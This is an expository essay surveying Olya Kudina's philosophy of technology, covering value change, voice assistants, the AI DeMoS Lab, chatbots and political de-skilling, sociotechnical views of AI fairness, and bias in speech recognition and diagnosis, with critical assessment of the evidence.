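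Her example of action is privacy. Smart speakers need a microphone that is always listening. Some users have found ways to limit this, though people often assume that they must either accept it or give up the device. The designers of Project Alias built a cover that feeds a speaker white noise until its owner says a wake word they have chosen, and other people unplug the speaker at certain times of day.

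The value she considers is good communication. Non-native speakers of English tend to blame their own language when a voice assistant mishears them, so they plan what they say to it. One study found that short waiting times, interruptions and misheard words harmed children's speech. Another researcher concluded that children learn to expect instant answers. In 2018 Amazon tried out a children's version of its Echo speaker that encouraged "please" and "thank you", but Kudina asks whether parents should leave teaching manners to a device.

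This is good evidence that assistants affect habits, but much weaker evidence that they change what people mean by good communication. A child who is curt with a smart speaker may still think politeness matters, and one of the studies Kudina cites found that giving orders to a device did not make adults ruder to other people. The studies date from 2018 to 2020, and assistants that handle longer conversations may encourage different habits.

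### By what standard can anyone criticise a technology?

Suppose people who grow up with smart speakers stop seeing a microphone in the living room as a threat to privacy. They have lost something by their grandparents' values, but not by their own. If values change along with technology, it is unclear what standard anyone could use to criticise the speakers.

Kudina raises this problem herself and responds to it in the conclusion of her book. She relies on studies of appropriation rather than a fixed standard. These studies, she writes, do not "pass a judgment based on external criteria". She doubts that the available standards are as neutral as they look. Critics of Value Sensitive Design have traced its list of values to the computing profession and to American ideals of the 1960s.

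People can still criticise a technology on this view, because people, technologies and culture are all sources of values, and a technology that serves one value can conflict with another. Kudina's example is the apps that tracked coronavirus infections. Their designers took great care over privacy but assumed that everybody had a smartphone and could use it well, so people could criticise the apps on grounds of inclusion. Studies of citizens' views also suggested that too much emphasis on privacy could weaken solidarity.

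*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* adds a practical test of whether a revised value resolves the situation that prompted the inquiry. The result depends on the world as well as on what people believe. For example, a new idea of fair shares fails if it leaves people hungry, even if it is popular.

A weakness of this test is that unease can also fade because people get used to something or give up, and the theory has no clear way to distinguish either from learning. It also matters whose unease counts. Jane settled the question of the bread to her own satisfaction without asking Bob, and the authors remark that it would have made sense to involve him. Noëmi Manders-Huits, a critic of Value Sensitive Design, warned against deriving what is right from facts about what people value. Kudina cites this warning, but it also applies to her own method, because interviews can show that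 a value is shifting but not whether the shift is an improvement.

Van de Poel deals with this more directly by separating the question of why people's values changed from the question of whether the change was good. A person can accept an explanation of a change and still call the change progress, decline or neither, and may even judge it by values they believe never change.

He then asks what such moral values could be. If they are simply desires, they can change easily, but it is hard to avoid concluding that anything people want is good. If they are objective features of the world, they provide a firm standard, but it is hard to explain how anyone knows them. He suggests thinking of values as beliefs about what is good. A change in values is then justified if new information or experience justifies the new belief. Since people lack experience with new technologies, they can have good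 reason to change their minds later.

He therefore sees the pill differently. He accepts that people's opinions about sex changed, and probably their desires too, but sees nothing in the case that would have changed what is morally acceptable. It would follow that if homosexuality is acceptable now, it was already acceptable before the pill, and the people who condemned it were wrong. Kudina's account describes how attitudes shifted but does not by itself support the conclusion that those people were wrong.

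Her answer therefore succeeds only in part. It shows that people can keep criticising technologies while values change, because they can question one value by appealing to other values. It does not explain what makes a changed value better or worse. Her objection to servile female voices relies on gender equality, a standard she does not derive from the lemniscate. Van de Poel's distinction would let her keep her account of how values change and add a separate argument for that standard. But he leaves open how anyone can know which moral values are right, and whether experts or a democratic process should decide.

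## What does she study and argue about AI?

Kudina, van de Poel and Nickel argue that people usually revise their values by working through a problem with others. Much of that discussion now takes place on social media or with the help of chatbots. Most of Kudina's recent work on AI is about how such systems affect democracy.

### The AI DeMoS Lab

Kudina founded the AI DeMoS Lab at TU Delft, according to Mondai (2024), an AI centre on the Delft campus. She directs it with Nazli Cila, a design researcher. The name stands for AI as Deliberative Multimodal Systems. The systems are "multimodal" because people can express themselves through them in text, images and speech. According to TU Delft's *AI DeMoS Lab*, two questions guide the lab's work: how AI affects the way people practise and understand democracy, and how to design and use AI responsibly so that citizens can take a meaningful part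 in it.

The name also plays on "demos", the Greek word for the people as a political body. TU Delft says AI can count as a demos, a unit of democratic society, because it gives people a way to express themselves. This is a weak reason, since newspapers and telephones do that too, and people don't count them as part of the public.

Kudina is the daily supervisor of three of the four doctoral students named in TU Delft's *Projects*, and Cila is the daily supervisor of the fourth. Dmitry Muravyov studies how synthetic media, such as deepfakes and imitated voices, change what faces, authenticity and evidence mean to people. He wants to develop media literacy teaching that takes these changes into account. Jordi Viader Guerrero studies algorithmic social media feeds and hopes to find designs that would make using them a form of democratic participation.

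Kudina helped develop a different way to design tools for digital phenotyping, which uses data from phones and other devices to diagnose or predict mental illness. *Digital Phenotyping as Felt Informatics*, a 2025 paper by Karin Bogdanova, Cila and colleagues, proposes this approach. It gives priority to how people live with and feel their condition, while still providing data that clinicians can use. Bogdanova, an anthropologist, is concerned that the pursuit of efficiency could reinforce unequal power relations within psychiatry. She told Delta, the university's news site, that she expects healthcare to absorb all kinds of personal data. Before it does, she wants people to think about whether patients will control that data and what nurses will do.

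Syafira Fitri Auliya's project is about voters' privacy. Political campaigns can use AI to build detailed profiles from people's social media data and send each person tailored propaganda. In *AI versus AI for democracy* (2024), Auliya, Kudina and colleagues explore a defence based on adversarial machine learning, in which small changes to data lead a model to wrong conclusions. For instance, slight changes to someone's posts might make a campaign's software misjudge which issues would sway them.

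The authors examine this defence only as a conceptual possibility. A campaign could respond by retraining its software on the altered data, and the defence does nothing about propaganda sent to everybody. In another study, Auliya, Kudina and Ding concluded that good deliberation before an election requires education, self-reflection, diverse information, critical thinking and openness to others, as well as privacy.

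It is unclear whether any of the four students has finished. An undated TU Delft page lists them all as doctoral candidates. It also lists a vacancy for a project on community-led design of AI in public spaces, although Delta counted five students. The lab's current status is also unclear. Bogdanova, Cila and Kudina gave it as their affiliation in 2025, and Mondai's *AI DeMoS Lab* still described it in the present tense in September 2026. But that description gives GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of synthetic media, so it is probably several years old.

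### Language models and political de-skilling

Kudina thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may weaken some of the abilities people need to deliberate. She and Bas de Boer, a philosopher at Twente, make this argument in an article that *AI and Ethics* published online in September 2024 and in print in June 2025.

Debates about chatbots and democracy usually concern misinformation, which makes it harder for people to judge claims and reach informed decisions. In *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, Kudina and de Boer (2024) argue that the models also affect people's ability to act politically. They call this political de-skilling, meaning a loss of the capacity for critical engagement and collective action. If they are right, even a chatbot that made no factual errors could cause this loss.

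Their argument draws partly on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who distinguished speech from language. For Arendt, people show who they are by speaking and acting in front of others, who may see things differently. Language can also be merely a tool for getting something done, and "functionalization" in the article's title refers to this use. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to write an objection to the closure of a library. The letter may be better than one they would have written, but the resident has not had to work out what the library means to them or defend that view to a neighbour.

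The other part comes from Michel Foucault's work on counter-conduct, his term for refusing to be governed in a particular way and seeking another. His examples included medieval religious groups that rejected the clergy's guidance. To resist this way, people have to notice how someone is steering them and imagine an alternative. Both may become harder if people get used to accepting ready-made wording.

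Kudina and de Boer do not think this outcome is inevitable. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology alone determines how society develops. Their remedy is parrhesia, an ancient Greek practice of frank speech that Foucault studied late in his life. The speaker says what they believe is true despite the personal risk. A chatbot can produce blunt sentences, but it has no job or reputation to lose, so the person has to take the risk. Kudina and de Boer think people can form themselves as political actors in relation to language models by speaking this way.

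The people who most need this remedy may be the least able to use it, because frank speech requires the critical ability that language models supposedly weaken. Frank speech also depends on individual courage, is riskier for people with little power, and does not by itself change how companies design chatbots.

### What the evidence says about de-skilling

Kudina and de Boer's argument is philosophical, and testing it would require comparing people's political abilities over time, with and without chatbots. Most recent evidence concerns other effects. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, found that larger models were only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones. This is somewhat reassuring about propaganda, though the experiment tested single messages, not conversations.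 The finding has little bearing on de-skilling, because people can lose practice at arguing without changing their opinions.

*Language, agency, and deliberation*, a paper on citizen participation, compares two contributions to a local consultation. In one, a participant says that the state should consider "our point of view", and in the other, a participant demands that the state fulfil its commitment. Standard software assigns both the same topic and sentiment, although the first participant is asking to be heard and the second is holding the state to a promise. Language models can now imitate such contributions cheaply, and people in controlled tests could not tell the imitations from real ones. These findings support Kudina and de Boer's distinction between producing political language and engaging in politics, but they do not show that citizens have lost any ability.

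Other scholars also think the focus on misinformation is too narrow. In *Truth, text, and technology*, Becker (2026) argues that the rule of law depends on the relationship citizens and institutions have through texts, and that the disruption of this relationship is the deeper threat. Unlike Becker, who is concerned with institutions, Kudina and de Boer focus on what happens to the citizen.

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali reach a more mixed verdict. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), they reviewed projects that used language models to summarise public submissions, find statements many people could support, represent individual voters or moderate discussions. Some projects did well by their own measures. In one, GPT-4 wrote new statements based on participants' opinions about abortion policy, and 84 percent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured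 their view excellently or exceptionally.

Other projects come closer to what Kudina and de Boer fear, because the software partly forms or expresses a person's political views for them. One team used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict a person's political preferences, so that a model could stand in for that person in a collective decision. In another project, a chatbot interviewed people about their values and reduced each conversation to a few of them, which Lazar and Manuali call "very lossy compression".

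Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them would defeat their purpose, and that people who deeply disagree need fair and transparent procedures. Kudina and de Boer are concerned for similar reasons, as they also value political participation for more than its results.

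The disagreement is about informal politics. Lazar and Manuali think language models can strengthen the public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Kudina and de Boer see a danger in using them there, because much critical engagement and collective action is informal. Both pairs could be right about different uses. A chatbot that explains the city budget to a tenants' group may help it act, but if the chatbot writes every tenant's complaint, the tenants may have less reason to meet.

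What a tool's designers want deliberation to achieve also matters. Connor (2026), a linguistic anthropologist, studied Polis, a platform where people post short statements and vote on each other's. Connor argues that Polis and its experiments with language models reshape participation around a particular vision of consensus. That would be a loss on Arendt's view, because she valued public life for bringing different perspectives together and did not think it had to end in agreement.

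### What users do with a chatbot's portrait of them

Kudina's more recent work gives users a more active role. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), the philosopher Anthony Longo and Kudina study people who ask ChatGPT to describe them or to tell them something they do not know about themselves. Longo and Kudina use her figure-eight model of interpretation to trace what happens after people make these requests.

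At first, users often enjoy feeling seen by the system, but then they notice that the portrait doesn't quite fit. The blogger Adam Chandler found his flattering but generic, and wrote that it "sounded like me without being about me". The journalist Eric Hal Schwartz asked for a picture of his life and had to tell ChatGPT that he was a writer, not a photographer. Correcting the portrait makes people clarify how they see themselves. Many then share the result. On Reddit, users joked that ChatGPT's description fitted practically everyone there. Over time, people learn what to expect from the model and adjust their prompts, and developers may retrain the model in turn.

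Longo and Kudina use these cases to answer critics who say that postphenomenology deals only with individuals and ignores politics. They argue that even a private exchange with a chatbot has a collective side, because the model draws on what many people have written, including their prejudices. Users who compare their portraits in public also help decide which ways of presenting oneself count as acceptable. Longo and Kudina reject the claim that algorithms replace introspection, arguing that users negotiate the system's output and that their agency is "distributed, not eclipsed".

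This is a more hopeful picture than the one Kudina drew with de Boer, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting mainly of blog posts, press articles, a Reddit thread and a few academic studies. People who accept a flattering portrait have little reason to write about it, so the cases show that users can push back but not how often they do. Longo and Kudina also use "political" very broadly. Joking with strangers about a chatbot's description takes some judgement, but it is far from the collective action that Kudina and de Boer fear people will become unable to take.

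Longo and Kudina also question the common demand to open the "black box" of AI by disclosing how a system works. They think people who make this demand wrongly look for politics inside the software. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. Just as the university is not another building, an algorithm's political meaning is not another fact about its code. The public may not understand disclosed code, while ride-share drivers have learned to exploit Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

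The drivers are a favourable example, however, because they see prices change every day and can compare their experiences. A person wrongly flagged for fraud may see only one decision, and cannot tell from it whether the system treats a whole group unfairly. Finding that out usually requires access to the data or the model. Longo and Kudina accept that audits of both have a place, so their argument is stronger against relying on transparency alone than against transparency itself.

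### AI as a sociotechnical system

In an earlier article, *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) object to talk of "fair algorithms" or "explainable AI" because it implies that fairness and explainability depend on the technology alone. They give the example of an algorithm that helps a government agency find possible welfare fraud.

Researchers have proposed several conflicting mathematical measures of fairness. To choose among them, the agency has to know which kinds of unfairness might occur and who most needs protection. Whether the outcome is fair also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can submit evidence and appeal to someone independent.

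To the technologies, people and social rules that make up any sociotechnical system, van de Poel had added two elements for AI:

- Artificial agents are systems that have no intentions but can adapt to their surroundings on their own.
- Technical rules govern how artificial agents interact with one another and with other technologies, much as social rules govern how people interact.

Kudina and van de Poel argue that AI may change energy networks, transport or democracy more deeply than other inventions do if it adds new basic elements to these systems. In older systems, only people could learn from experience and adjust how things worked. For example, AI could let people trade energy in real time, but it could also make the grid vulnerable in new ways.

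On this view, testing the model alone can miss much of the risk. The same fraud detector does less harm where staff check every case than where benefits stop automatically. Designers therefore have to consider working rules and appeal procedures as well as software. Kudina and van de Poel add that ethical guidelines are not enough, because somebody has to coordinate technical, social and economic choices, which "requires politics".

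Their article introduces a special issue of *Minds and Machines*, whose contributors offer more specific remedies. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency's AI system wrongly put many citizens in high-risk categories. They propose warning officials when to distrust the system. Alfrink and colleagues want designers to make AI systems open to challenge, for instance by letting people request a human review.

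Kudina and van de Poel hold that people remain the moral agents, although AI helps shape their decisions. An official therefore cannot pass all the blame to the algorithm. But if software, officials, politicians and laws all contributed to an injustice, each person involved can blame the others, and the article offers no general rule for dividing responsibility among them. Another contribution, by Santoni de Sio and colleagues, does more to address this by proposing that responsibility in automated driving be allocated according to how far each person was involved in the decisions.

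### Bias in speech recognition and medical diagnosis

Kudina has also worked on bias in specific AI systems. In 2023 she published *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition* with Siyuan Feng, Bence Mark Halpern and Odette Scharenborg, according to TU Delft's *O. (Olya) Kudina*. The subject relates to her point that voice assistants do not understand every speaker.

In *Co-designing diagnosis*, a paper she co-wrote about machine learning systems that help doctors diagnose patients, she is more sympathetic to bias. The paper argues that trying to eradicate bias from these systems distracts from the interpretation that diagnosis involves, in which bias can be productive. This resembles Gadamer's idea that nobody can understand anything without prior expectations. For example, a doctor looking at a scan would not know what to look for without training and memories of earlier patients.

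The two papers are compatible only if "bias" means different things in them. A speech recogniser that often fails people with a certain accent makes a systematic error at their expense, and that kind of bias is not productive. Doctors' expectations can cause the same kind of error. A doctor who thinks of heart attacks as a man's illness may miss them in women, and a system that learns from that doctor's records may repeat the mistake. Interpretation requires expectations, but someone still has to check which ones harm patients.

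### Advice on design and policy

Kudina addresses fellow academics through The Young Academy's AI Challenge, but her most direct recommendations on AI are for designers and policymakers, in her chapter with Longo. Kudina and Longo advise designers to build in "productive friction", through interfaces that let people see alternatives and revise or contest a system's output, instead of offering only comfort and fluency. Companies may have little reason to do this if users prefer a smoother product.

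Longo and Kudina urge policymakers to look beyond transparency. Alongside audits, they want them to support evaluations in which the public takes part, and to assess how AI makes people visible to others and how people make it part of their lives. Such evaluations take time, and a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) warned in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) that efforts to make AI safe and bring it under democratic regulation are already not keeping up with the technology.

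In the chapter, Kudina and van de Poel cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel to support their view that the technical and moral sides of AI are always intertwined. They argue that anyone who changes an AI system's technology must therefore recognise that the technology already favours certain moral views. The citation touches on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions, but the chapter does not otherwise discuss alignment or AI safety.
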